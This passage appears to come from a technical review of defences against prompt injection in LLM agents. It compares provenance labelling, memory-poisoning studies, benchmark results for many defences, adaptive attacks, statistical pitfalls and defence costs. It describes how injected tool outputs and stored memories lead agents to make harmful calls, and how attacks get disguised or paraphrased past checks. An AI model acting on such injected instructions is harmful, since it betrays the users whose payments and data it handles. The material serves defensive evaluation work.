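| Fault | Attack success | Harmless actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Source missing from 20% of records | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing from 20% of records | 0% | 78.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
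| 10% of risky calls marked as read-only | 11.2% | 100% |

The layer treats anything without a record as untrusted, so missing records make the agent less useful but not less secure. Wrong records do let attacks through, and Xu and colleagues exclude forged records from their guarantee. They also exclude cases in which an attacker tricks the user into a real confirmation. Their tests cover only a single agent and don't cover harm that builds up from several low-risk calls.

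Users could tire of confirming every payment based on memory. Louck's system also accepts a value if two independent trusted sources support it, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank. Otherwise, it asks for a single-use approval for one exact action. When Louck removed these options, attack success stayed at zero, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

Both systems depend on the platform recording the source correctly when the text first arrives. If the platform stores that record separately from the text, it can survive a lot of rewriting. Louck tested this with Mem0, a widely used memory system in which a language model extracts facts and rewrites stored entries. Attacks succeeded in 50% of the 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through in both cases.

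### Where five models stopped a marked injection

Some models drop an injection when they write the summary. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, March 2026) put a unique marker in each injected text and recorded how far the marker got. The stages were exposure (the marker appears in a tool result), storage (the agent writes it to memory), relay (a second agent reads it) and execution (it appears in the arguments of an outgoing call). The study covers 764 runs on five models: 428 attacked runs without a defence, 80 attacked runs with one and 256 runs without an attack.

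In the relay scenario, one agent read a web page and saved a summary, and a second agent acted on the summary. Every model saw the marker. After that, they differed sharply:

| Model | Runs | Marker stored | Marker relayed | Marker executed | Where the attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Nowhere |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Nowhere |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | At storage in 17 runs, nowhere in 3 |
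| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | At storage |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | At storage |

No model stored the marker and then refused to act on it, so the outcome in this test depended on the agent that wrote the summary. Wang suggests using a resistant model for that step to protect the agents that come after it.

The study tracks an exact string of characters, so a summary that dropped the string but kept the instruction in other words would count as clean. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of laundering. Wang reports that the Claude summaries were free of the attack, but the absence of the string alone can't establish that. The injections were also blunt and artificial, so a resistant model in the middle is a useful extra layer rather than a replacement for labels.

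Results also depended on how the text reached the agent. DeepSeek carried out none of the 24 attacks already stored in its memory, but all 8 that arrived in a tool result. A team that tested only one of these channels would have judged the model either safe or defenceless. The defences in the study also failed on some channels. One filter checked only what the agent wrote to memory, so it missed records stored before the session began. In the relay and tool-result scenarios, every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded under all four defence settings.

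The delay between the injection and the harmful call also varied. GPT-4o-mini usually made the call one step after the injection appeared, but some DeepSeek runs took up to 12 steps and finished the user's whole task first. A monitor that checks only the next few steps after an injection would miss these later calls.

### What happens in later sessions

Wang's relay test ends with the second agent. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows single injections through as many as 60 sessions. It chains AgentDojo tasks into 155 runs. Each task is a new session with a fresh context, but the agent's memory and the state of the simulated environment carry over. The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool output, usually in the first session.

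They tested five memory systems without any defence. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 runs that stay within one working environment. In the last column, another model had improved the attack text for each memory system:

| Memory system | Runs in which the attack was stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions that carried it out | The same, improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
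| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stored nearly every injection but retrieved far fewer, apparently because it returns short facts rather than the full record. Storage alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. The agent's behaviour in the first session is also a poor measure, because with Graphiti the improved attack succeeded immediately in only 4.3% of runs, but the agent carried it out at least once later in 30.1%.

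The injections can also spread, because an agent that acts on a poisoned note may save a record of what it did, and that record can mislead it again. Deleting the original note would leave these records in place.

In runs that mixed all four working environments, Letta started with an empty memory and carried out the attack in about 15% of later sessions, including some more than 30 sessions after the injection. When Yang and colleagues first filled its memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, it never carried out the attack. Memora, with its memory filled the same way, still did so at least once in 45% of runs. Testing with an empty memory could therefore lead a team to choose the wrong system.

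### Checks for a deployed agent

The runtime should save a source identifier with every stored item, in a field that the model cannot edit. Summaries and messages to other agents should carry the identifiers of everything the model had read when it wrote them. The runtime should treat any item without an identifier as untrusted. After an attack, the team can use the identifiers to find the notes that the agent derived from a poisoned one.

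When the agent recalls a stored item, the runtime should restore the item's label before the model reads it, and check the label again when the agent proposes a consequential action. The memory search also has to return the user's confirmation along with the item. In a test by Xu and colleagues with 20 distracting memories, the system allowed only 79.4% of legitimate actions when it retrieved ten items, because the confirmation was often missing. It allowed 99.0% when it retrieved twenty.

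The tests should match the deployment in the number of steps, how the software shortens the context, how much is already in memory and the channels through which outside text arrives. Wang and colleagues' survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark in its catalogue that covers the complete provenance chain, so a team will probably have to assemble its own test. A marker like the one in *Kill-Chain Canaries* is an easy way to start. Someone should also read a sample of the stored notes, because paraphrasing an instruction removes the marker.

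## Measuring how much a defence lowers attack success

To judge a defence, a tester needs to know how often attacks succeed without it, on the same model with the same tasks and attacks. A defence that lets 4% of attacks through stops nine in ten of those that would otherwise succeed if the undefended rate is 40%, but makes little difference if that rate is only 5%.

### A fair test

A fair test of a defence goes like this:

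1. Fix the model version, the tools, the tasks and the attack texts. Set the defence's thresholds on other data.
2. Run the agent without the defence, both on the attacked cases and on the same tasks without an attack.
3. For each attacker goal, check that the agent can achieve it when the user asks for it directly.
4. Run the defended agent on exactly the same cases and record the outcome of each one.
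5. Report all four rates with counts and confidence intervals, for each suite as well as overall.
6. Let an attacker who knows the defence revise the attacks. Run the revised attacks on the undefended agent too.

Researchers can easily make a defence look better on a test than it will perform in use by adjusting its alarm threshold afterwards. Corll avoided this by fixing the filter's threshold before generating any attacks.

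Attacks that the agent is unable to carry out can't be used to measure a defence. When Narisetty and colleagues ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B on part of AgentDojo's Workspace suite, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so any defence tested on this suite alone would have had a perfect score. The agent could achieve only three of the six attacker goals when asked directly. In one run they examined, it read the planted text, ignored it and answered the user's question.

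Reporting the outcome of each case separately can also reveal attacks that a defence makes more likely to succeed. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that puts delimiters around outside text. Their percentages imply that on GPT-4o, one family of attacks succeeded in 221 of 665 cases without the delimiters and in 323 with them. The other two families became less successful, so the average over all three rose only from 26.17% to 27.27%.

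The code that scores the runs can be wrong too. In their survey of prompt injection, Wang and colleagues warn that fixed checks can miss an attack that achieves its purpose in a slightly different form, which makes attack success look too low. In the FIDES tests, attack success looked too high because AgentDojo counted some calls that the runtime had already blocked. Reading the logs of a sample of runs helps catch such errors.

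### Fourteen defences in one set-up

Papers on these defences use different models, attacks and versions of AgentDojo, so their published rates are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran 14 defences, including their own, on the 949 attack cases and 97 attack-free tasks of the later AgentDojo release. Three of the defences are new here. IPIGuard restricts the agent to a graph of permitted tool calls, Task Shield blocks steps that don't serve the user's request, and ProvSEEK investigates where evidence came from. These are the results for two of the three models, in percent:

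| Defence | GPT-4o: attack success | GPT-4o: utility under attack | GPT-4o: false positives | Qwen3-Max: attack success | Qwen3-Max: utility under attack | Qwen3-Max: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 50.4 | 0 | 33.2 | 57.7 | 0 |
| Delimiters | 27.3 | 54.9 | 0 | 28.1 | 60.3 | 0 |
| Repeating the user's request | 18.6 | 65.2 | 0 | 29.8 | 60.6 | 0 |
| Preselected tools | 5.6 | 57.9 | 17.5 | 0 | 9.4 | 95.9 |
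| IPIGuard | 5.3 | 63.2 | 44.3 | 8.8 | 67.5 | 39.2 |
| Trained classifier | 9.8 | 27.2 | 64.9 | 17.9 | 30.2 | 63.9 |
| Task Shield | 4.9 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 5.7 | 50.3 | 12.4 |
| MELON | 1.0 | 30.3 | 23.7 | 1.7 | 41.1 | 14.4 |
| MELON with added prompt text | 1.2 | 45.1 | 28.9 | 1.7 | 52.8 | 16.5 |
| CausalArmor | 12.2 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 12.0 | 53.4 | 66.0 |
| AttriGuard | 4.1 | 72.3 | 25.8 | 7.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 |
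| AgentArmor | 0.5 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 2.9 | 50.0 | 9.3 |
| TraceAegis | 1.9 | 50.7 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 47.5 | 34.0 |
| ProvSEEK | 14.1 | 28.6 | 55.7 | 17.0 | 30.0 | 50.5 |
| AgentSentry | 0 | 74.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 82.5 | 4.1 |

AgentSentry has the best combination of rates on both models. AttriGuard comes close on utility under attack, but it intervenes in about a quarter of the harmless tasks. MELON stops nearly every attack, but on GPT-4o the agent completes far fewer attacked tasks with MELON than with no defence.

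An agent can still complete a harmless task after a defence intervenes. On GPT-4o, CausalArmor intervened in 56 of the 97 harmless tasks, but the agent still completed 69 of the 97, only seven fewer than without a defence. Readers therefore need both the false positive rate and benign utility to judge how a defence affects harmless tasks.

The attack columns average three families of attack with equal weight. The published percentages fit families of 665, 140 and 144 cases, which match the sizes of the Workspace and Slack suites combined, the Travel suite and the Banking suite. Zhang and colleagues seem to have used each family on different suites. If so, we can't tell from the results whether a defence did badly because of the kind of attack or the kind of task. AttriGuard's worst result, 16.43% attack success on Qwen3-Max, would then come entirely from travel tasks, on which it also did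 poorly in its own paper.

Weighting every case equally also changes the margins. On GPT-4o, it increases AgentSentry's lead over AttriGuard in average utility under attack from 1.84 percentage points to 3.5 points (33 of 949 cases).

### Differences from the original papers

Zhang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and a team usually knows best how to configure its own system. For four of the defences, the attack success rates can be compared with those in the original papers:

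| Defence | Original paper | Tests by Zhang and colleagues, three models |
|---|---|---|
| MELON with added prompt text | 0.32% | 1.19% to 2.14% |
| CausalArmor | 0.29% | 12.02% to 12.95% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 1.54% to 7.26% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 0.48% to 2.86% |

The biggest differences are for CausalArmor and AttriGuard, which are closely related to AgentSentry. The comparison may still have been fair. The AttriGuard team left out some attack cases, CausalArmor depends heavily on its scoring model, and the attacks and the agents' models differed. AgentArmor also did slightly better in the new tests than in its own paper. An independent team would have to run all these systems to settle the matter.

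AgentSentry's reported lead also shrank between versions of the paper. Zhang and colleagues first reported that its average utility under attack was 20.8 to 33.6 percentage points above the strongest baselines. In the revised version, the lead is 1.84 to 7.60 points. AgentSentry's own average rose slightly, from 74.55% to 76.10%, so the lead shrank because the baselines were stronger.

AttriGuard is the strongest baseline on all three models in the revised version. Without it, AgentSentry would lead the next-best defence by 8.9 to 15.0 points, still well below the original claim, so something else must also have changed, such as the other baselines or the attack cases. The revised figures are the ones to use.

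### No successes in 949 cases

AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each model, but this doesn't prove that its true attack success rate is zero. Suppose every attack has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no success in 949 cases is then $(1-p)^{949}$. The upper end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

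$$(1-p)^{949} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/949} \approx 0.0039.$$

A defence that lets through 0.39% of attacks could still get a perfect score by chance. Over 10,000 attacks, it would let through about 39.

Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the cases are independent. AgentDojo builds its 949 cases from 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals, so many cases share a task or a goal. As an extreme, suppose that attacks with the same goal either all get past the defence or all fail. The test would then contain only 35 independent observations, and the upper limit would be $1 - 0.025^{1/35}$, or about 10%. The right figure probably lies between 0.39% and 10%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Zhang and colleagues add that their interval doesn't cover changes in the model or variation between runs.

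The false positive rates are much less certain because they come from only 97 harmless tasks. AgentSentry's 2 interventions on GPT-4o give an interval of 0.25% to 7.25%, and its 4 on Qwen3-Max give 1.13% to 10.22%, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance. AttriGuard's 25 interventions on GPT-4o give an interval of roughly 18% to 35%, so its higher rate is not due to chance.

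### Four models on three tasks

No attack succeeded against AgentSentry on any of three models, but all three faced the same 949 cases, so the results are not 2,847 independent cases. Treating them as independent would wrongly lower the upper limit on attack success to 0.13%. Corll calls this error pseudo-replication. If a tester runs four models on three tasks, the twelve runs are not independent, because runs on the same task have the same structure and opportunities for an attack.

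Suppose a tester runs an attack against four models on three tasks, and it succeeds against every model on one task and against none on the other two. The attack success rate is 33%, and treating the 12 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 65%. But the models' results matched on every task, so the test effectively has only three observations, and the interval for one success in three is about 1% to 91%. Testing a fifth model would add some information about models but almost none about other tasks.

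Corll recommends resampling by task. The tester draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the runs of each drawn task together. The tester then computes the rate for this new sample, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval.

Resampling can't make up for having very few tasks, though. A planned follow-up to Corll's experiment would have compared three attacked tasks with six harmless controls. There are 84 ways to choose three items from nine, so even perfect separation would give a p-value of 1/84, or about 0.012, and any overlap would raise it. Corll concluded that the experiment needed new tasks rather than more runs.

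Narisetty and colleagues ran their whole study three times on one model and got nearly identical averages, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for the defended agent. This is good evidence that the result is reproducible on their 24 user tasks, but it doesn't show what would happen on other tasks.

### Tasks that need outside content

A defence can also get a low attack success rate by keeping the agent from using what it reads. This costs little utility if the user's request already settles everything the agent should do. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks and therefore flatter defences that suppress outside content. Their own benchmark, AgentPI, tests context-dependent tasks, in which the right action depends on something the agent finds along the way. It has five types,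 illustrated here with simple examples:

| Type of task | Example | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a named tool | Check the balance with the balance tool | The agent calls a transfer tool instead |
| Fill in an argument | Pay the amount on the invoice | The amount |
| Decide a condition | Pay if the invoice says the work is finished | Whether the work appears finished |
| Calculate | Order from the cheapest of three suppliers | How the agent compares the prices |
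| Follow a document | Do what the landlord's notices ask | The notices contain an extra, harmful instruction |

Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini, including Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent and MELON almost eliminated the attacks that switch tools or add instructions to a document the user wants the agent to follow. None of the eight dealt well with false arguments, false conditions and distorted calculations. In these attacks the agent calls a permitted tool for an apparently legitimate reason, so checking only which tool it calls doesn't reveal the attack.

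Progent had the lowest success rate for attacks that switch tools, but its benign utility fell below 30%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low utility to Progent blocking legitimate instructions that resemble attacks. Simple measures such as delimiters and paraphrasing left utility almost unchanged but gave little protection. Wang and colleagues separately reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not support context-dependent tasks.

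These results come from a single small model, so the exact rates may not carry over to others. The criticism of existing benchmarks is also slightly too broad, since AgentDojo does contain some context-dependent tasks, such as the one with the landlord's notices. But a few such tasks barely affect an overall average, and an evaluation can leave them out, as AttriGuard does with some. It's better to report benign utility separately for tasks that need outside content, since that figure matters more than the overall average for an agent that pays invoices.

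### Attackers who know the defence

All the rates in the comparison of 14 defences come from fixed attacks, whereas a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try a different one. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to improve their attacks, while tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues also cite a detector that perfectly separated text containing attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks, but missed 69% of attacks on a different test and all of them after the attacker adapted.

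In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven defences in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. With the model Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded against MELON, the filter PIGuard and the specially trained model MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

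However, the two rates come from different cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase therefore comes from the choice of cases, and running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would have shown how much. The result for MELON does agree with the AttriGuard team's adaptive test, in which the attacker defeated MELON in most cases.

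He and colleagues also built their own defence, RETA, by training a model to reason about whether its next action follows from the user's task. Every adaptive attack on RETA succeeded in less than 10% of 40 cases, which is at most three successes per attack. This is promising, but the sample is small and the team that built RETA also ran the test.

AgentSentry's adaptive test was smaller. Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 targeted attacks, 19 of which worked without a defence. AgentSentry prevented 17 of those 19. The other two, both parameter-poisoning attacks, give a success rate of 10.5%, with an interval of 1.3% to 33.1%. Zhang and colleagues note that the 36 attacks are variations on a few originals, so they are not an independent sample.

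AgentSentry rightly excludes the 17 attacks that failed without a defence, since including them would have made the defence look more effective than it was. But its test used a fixed set of attack variants, while the attacker in AttriGuard's test could keep revising each attack. That made AttriGuard's test harder, so AttriGuard's 7% to 10% and AgentSentry's 10.5% don't show which defence is more robust.

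Results for adaptive attacks should always include the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some cases evidently resist even a persistent attacker, but an attacker who can send the agent a hundred emails can still have a high chance of success when the single-attempt rate is low.

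### Whether fixed rules are harder to defeat

The defences that adaptive attacks defeated all depend on how a model reacts to the attacker's text, which the attacker can keep rewording until the model reacts differently. But rewording an invoice doesn't change its provenance label. To get past a check on that label, the attacker has to find a harmful action that the policy allows, obtain a wrong label or get the user to approve the call.

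There is little evidence of how well this class of defence withstands adaptive attacks, and most of it concerns Progent. Progent's checks are deterministic, but a language model writes the permissions for each task and can extend them as the agent reads more, so an attacker can try to influence that model. Progent's developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that between 0.5% and 4.2% of attacks aimed at the permission-writing model succeeded, with GPT-4o as the agent.

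Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the permissions. Their hand-made adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already approved:

| Suite | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
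| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it. Running the adaptive attack on the undefended agent would have tested this, but they did not do so. They acknowledge that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

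Progent was also expensive in lost work. On average, the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Deterministic checks are nonetheless probably harder to defeat, at least for the actions they forbid. If the policy requires the recipient of a payment to come from the user, and the labels are right, the check blocks payment to a recipient named in a forged invoice, however many versions the attacker tries. Filters and replay lack this protection, because each new wording is another chance to get through. But this argument is based on how the checks work, not on measurements. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds such tools, consider the tools' robustness against a serious, optimised attack still unproven.

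The advantage of a deterministic defence also extends only to what its policy restricts. If the policy lets an invoice supply the payment amount, an attacker can still falsify that amount. Tests should therefore let the attacker use permitted tools, plausible false values and requests that a tired user might approve. An attacker who only tries to improve the wording of an injection would miss the most likely weaknesses.

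### What results on older models are worth

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are old models, and a defence tested on them may have far fewer successful attacks to prevent on a newer model, or may work differently. Newer models don't all resist injections better. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max completed more harmless tasks than GPT-4o (85.57% against 78.35%), but attacks on it succeeded more often. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much more recent model, still carried out many stored attacks in the MemoryDojo tests.

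Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, far below the 26.2% against GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The tests are too different to compare directly, and Opus 4.5 is itself a 2025 model. But if a current model resists most fixed attacks without a defence, adding one can no longer lower attack success by 26 percentage points. With a baseline of 1%, only about nine of AgentDojo's 949 attacks would succeed without a defence. Stopping all nine would be weak evidence that the defence works, so the tester would need stronger attacks. The PACT tests already had this problem.

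A defence does as much harm to ordinary tasks when the undefended model already resists most injections. A defence that blocks 4% of harmless tasks may be worth using on a model that follows a third of all injections, but much less so on one that follows 1%. In the second case, its value depends on how persistent the attackers are and how much damage one successful attack can do.

Changing the agent's model can also change the defence itself. In an extreme case, the agent with the preselected list of tools completed 72% of harmless tasks on GPT-4o but only 6% on Qwen3-Max. Most replay defences also change with the agent's model because they run on it. A correctly labelled policy check will still forbid the same calls after an upgrade, but the new model may propose different calls.

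Published injection rates help in choosing a model, but they can't replace the undefended run in step 2. Whoever deploys the agent has to measure that baseline on the deployed model, and again on each new version.

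## Measuring what a defence costs

Most runs of a deployed agent contain no attack, but the defence usually works on all of them. When a user asks the agent to pay an honest invoice, the defence can make the payment slower and more expensive, or prevent it. A tester should record the different costs separately, because a defence can do well on one and badly on another:

| Cost | What to measure |
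|---|---|
| Latency | Time from the user's request to the final answer |
| Model calls | Calls by the agent and by the defence |
| Tokens | Input and output of every model involved |
| Lost tasks | The fall in benign utility |
| False alarms | Attack-free runs in which the defence intervenes |
| People's time | Writing policies, changing the agent, answering approval requests |

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents Tool-Guard, a defence against malicious tool descriptions. On AgentDojo, Tool-Guard used less than half as many tokens as Progent but took longer per task. A company that pays by the token might prefer Tool-Guard, while a user waiting for an answer would prefer Progent.

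### Why attacked and benign runs need separate timing

A hijacked agent may carry out the attacker's task as well as the user's, so attacks can lengthen the undefended runs used as a baseline. A defence that prevents this extra work then appears to add less computation than it does. He et al. noticed this when they measured AttriGuard, which runs the agent's model a second time at each step and should therefore use about twice as many tokens. Under attack, the agent's input tokens per run rose from 22,770 to 45,419 with Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 11,924 to 12,804 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the undefended Gemini agent had already used many tokens following injections. These counts exclude the separate model that rewrites the tool outputs.

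A defence can also shorten a run by ending the task early. In the same tests, the filter PIGuard cut the average run on Gemini from 11.48 to 6.66 seconds, but the agent completed only 11% of users' tasks, compared with 33% without a defence.

Attacks can also slow a defence down. *MINE* (2026), which mainly tested systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, found that two defences took two to three times as long under a conversational attack. One repeats the user's request around the outside text, and it took longer because the model followed the injection anyway and wrote long answers. The other runs a detector over the whole input, which the attack had made longer.

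Zhang and colleagues timed AgentSentry on both sorts of run, using Qwen3-Max:

| Average per run | Benign, no defence | Benign, AgentSentry | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 17.09 | 37.95 | 26.37 | 50.10 |
| Model calls | 4.49 | 8.04 | 4.53 | 9.59 |
| Tokens | 4,654 | 11,698 | 13,797 | 27,480 |

AgentSentry multiplied token use by 2.51 in benign runs and by 1.99 in attacked ones, so measuring only attacked runs would underestimate the increase for ordinary work. The benign runs cover all 97 tasks in AgentDojo, while the attacked runs cover the 560 cases in the Workspace suite. The difference between 17.09 seconds for benign runs and 26.37 seconds for attacked ones therefore reflects different tasks as well as the attacks, and each defended figure should be compared only with its own undefended baseline.

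AgentSentry added 3.55 model calls to the average benign run. If every model call except the last leads to one tool return, such a run has about 3.5 returns, so AgentSentry made roughly one extra call per return rather than one for each of its four replay conditions. This fits its design, because it can reuse the action the agent has already proposed, and it skips the purified conditions when the probe finds nothing to remove.

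### Ten thousand benign tasks a day

Suppose a company runs 10,000 benign tasks a day and its costs match AgentSentry's on AgentDojo:

| Effect of adding AgentSentry | Measured on AgentDojo | Over 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra run time | 20.86 seconds per task | 58 hours |
| Extra model calls | 3.55 per task | 35,500 |
| Extra tokens | 7,044 per task | 70 million |
| Interventions | 4 of 97 tasks | 412 |
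| Fall in completed tasks | 5 of 97 tasks | 515 |

The 58 hours are spread across many runs that can take place at once, so each user waits about 21 seconds longer on average. That delay hardly matters for a batch of invoices processed overnight, but it is a long time in a conversation. The price of the extra tokens depends on the model and on the mix of input and output, which providers usually charge for at different rates. Assuming, for illustration, an average of $2 per million tokens, they would cost about $140 a day.

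The estimate of 412 interventions a day is uncertain. The 95% interval for AgentSentry's false positive rate gives a range of 113 to 1,022 a day. Longer tasks may also produce more interventions. In the long-run tests, AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks, a rate that would produce about 940 interventions a day.

Whether 412 is a lot depends partly on how often attacks occur. If $q$ is the share of tasks that contain an attack, $f$ the false positive rate and $d$ the share of attacks that raise an alarm, then the number of false alarms per detected attack is

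$$\frac{(1-q)\,f}{q\,d}.$$

If one task in 1,000 is attacked and AgentSentry detects every attack, its false positive rate of 4.12% produces $0.999 \times 0.0412 / 0.001$, or about 41 false alarms per attack. About 98% of all alarms would then be false, even though AgentSentry has the lowest false positive rate among the compared defences that stop most attacks. If one task in 100 is attacked, there would be about 4 false alarms per attack.

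Even without a defence, only about a third of the attacks on Qwen3-Max succeeded, so AgentSentry would prevent three or four successful attacks a day and raise more than 100 false alarms for each one prevented. This may still be worthwhile if a successful attack can empty a bank account. The extra time spent on attacked runs matters little, because ten of them would add only about four minutes.

AttriGuard intervened in 23 of the same 97 harmless tasks. At that rate, 10,000 tasks that included 10 attacks would lead to about 2,370 interventions in harmless tasks, or 237 for each attack.

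### Interventions and lost tasks

An agent can still complete a task after the defence intervenes, so lost performance is measured by the fall in benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack. On Qwen3-Max, the agent completed 83 of the 97 tasks without the defence and 78 with it.

The agent completed five fewer tasks with AgentSentry, yet AgentSentry intervened in only four, so at least one task must have failed without an intervention, perhaps because the model's output varied between runs. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the agent completed three more harmless tasks with AgentSentry than without it, despite five interventions. The estimate of 515 lost tasks a day is therefore very rough. Repeating the harmless tasks several times, with and without the defence, would separate its effect from ordinary variation. Checking the logs would also establish whether each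 failed task followed an intervention.

AgentSentry used 2.51 times as many tokens per benign run, but about 2.67 times as many per completed task, because the agent completed fewer tasks. The difference is small here, but it would be much larger for a defence that makes half the tasks fail.

### CaMeL and RTBAS

The papers that introduced the label-based systems often report how much utility is lost, and Narisetty and colleagues collected their figures. CaMeL lowered task completion with o3 from 84% to 77%, and used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. RTBAS lost about 2% of utility. Narisetty and colleagues warn that their cost column mixes units, so these figures don't show that RTBAS has smaller drawbacks than CaMeL overall.

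CaMeL did much worse when He and colleagues ran it on other models:

| Measure | Gemini, no defence | Gemini, CaMeL | Llama, no defence | Llama, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign utility | 57.61% | 38.04% | 59.78% | 36.96% |
| Time per attacked run (seconds) | 11.48 | 165.47 | 14.23 | 105.44 |
| Input tokens per attacked run | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |
| Output tokens per attacked run | 811 | 22,727 | 467 | 3,242 |

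On Gemini, CaMeL used about 11 times as many input tokens and 28 times as many output tokens. One possible reason is that CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program for each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B may be worse at this than o3. The test sets and token-counting methods may also differ. Whatever the reason, the multiplier of 2.8 is a poor basis for budgeting for a different model.

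### AgentPI's eight defences

Wang and colleagues measured time and tokens for eight defences on GPT-4o-mini with AgentPI. The undefended agent is 100%:

| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Delimiters | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing | 97% | 101% | 108% |
| Added instruction in the prompt | 95% | 103% | 97% |
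| Preselected tools | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |

Task Shield takes about three times as long as the baseline because it makes extra model calls that must run one after another. Defences that only change the prompt add almost no time. Progent seems to be the fastest, but Wang and colleagues attribute its speed to early refusals, which also lower its benign utility. It completes the fewest legitimate tasks of the defences compared, so latency alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

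### Which figures can be compared

Figures from one set-up, with the same model and the same cases, are the safest to compare. For attacked runs on Qwen3-Max, Zhang and colleagues give these averages:

| Defence | Time (seconds) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.37 | 4.53 |
| AgentSentry | 50.10 | 9.59 |
| AttriGuard | 53.17 | 7.91 |
| ProvSEEK | 54.40 | 16.62 |
| AgentArmor | 55.94 | 11.66 |
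| TraceAegis | 83.80 | 16.35 |

The first four defences take about the same time, so protection and false alarms are better grounds for choosing between them. ProvSEEK makes more than twice as many calls as AttriGuard in nearly the same time, so counting calls is a poor substitute for timing the run. The comparison covers only attacked runs, so it doesn't show which of the five adds the least overhead in ordinary use.

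Even the ratio of a defended agent's run time to an undefended agent's can differ between papers. With AttriGuard, the agent took 2.0 times as long as without a defence in this test, but 2.8 to 2.9 times as long in the tests by He and colleagues. With MELON, it took 1.4 times as long on Gemini and 2.1 times as long on Llama in those tests, and 1.9 times as long in AgentPI. These ratios are good enough to distinguish a defence that doubles the run time from one that multiplies it by ten, but not to rank two defences that both roughly double it.

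Token counts are harder to compare because Zhang and colleagues include the calls that the defence makes, whereas He and colleagues count only the tokens of the agent's own model. A defence that runs its checks on a second model therefore appears to use fewer tokens under the second method, although its latency still includes the extra time.

### Writing policies and rebuilding the agent

Some of the largest costs come before the first run. Wang and colleagues reviewed how 41 published defences fit into an existing agent:

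| Change to the agent | Number of defences |
|---|---|
| Add a separate component | 22 |
| Change the structure of the prompt | 8 |
| Rebuild much of the agent | 7 |
| Replace the model | 4 |

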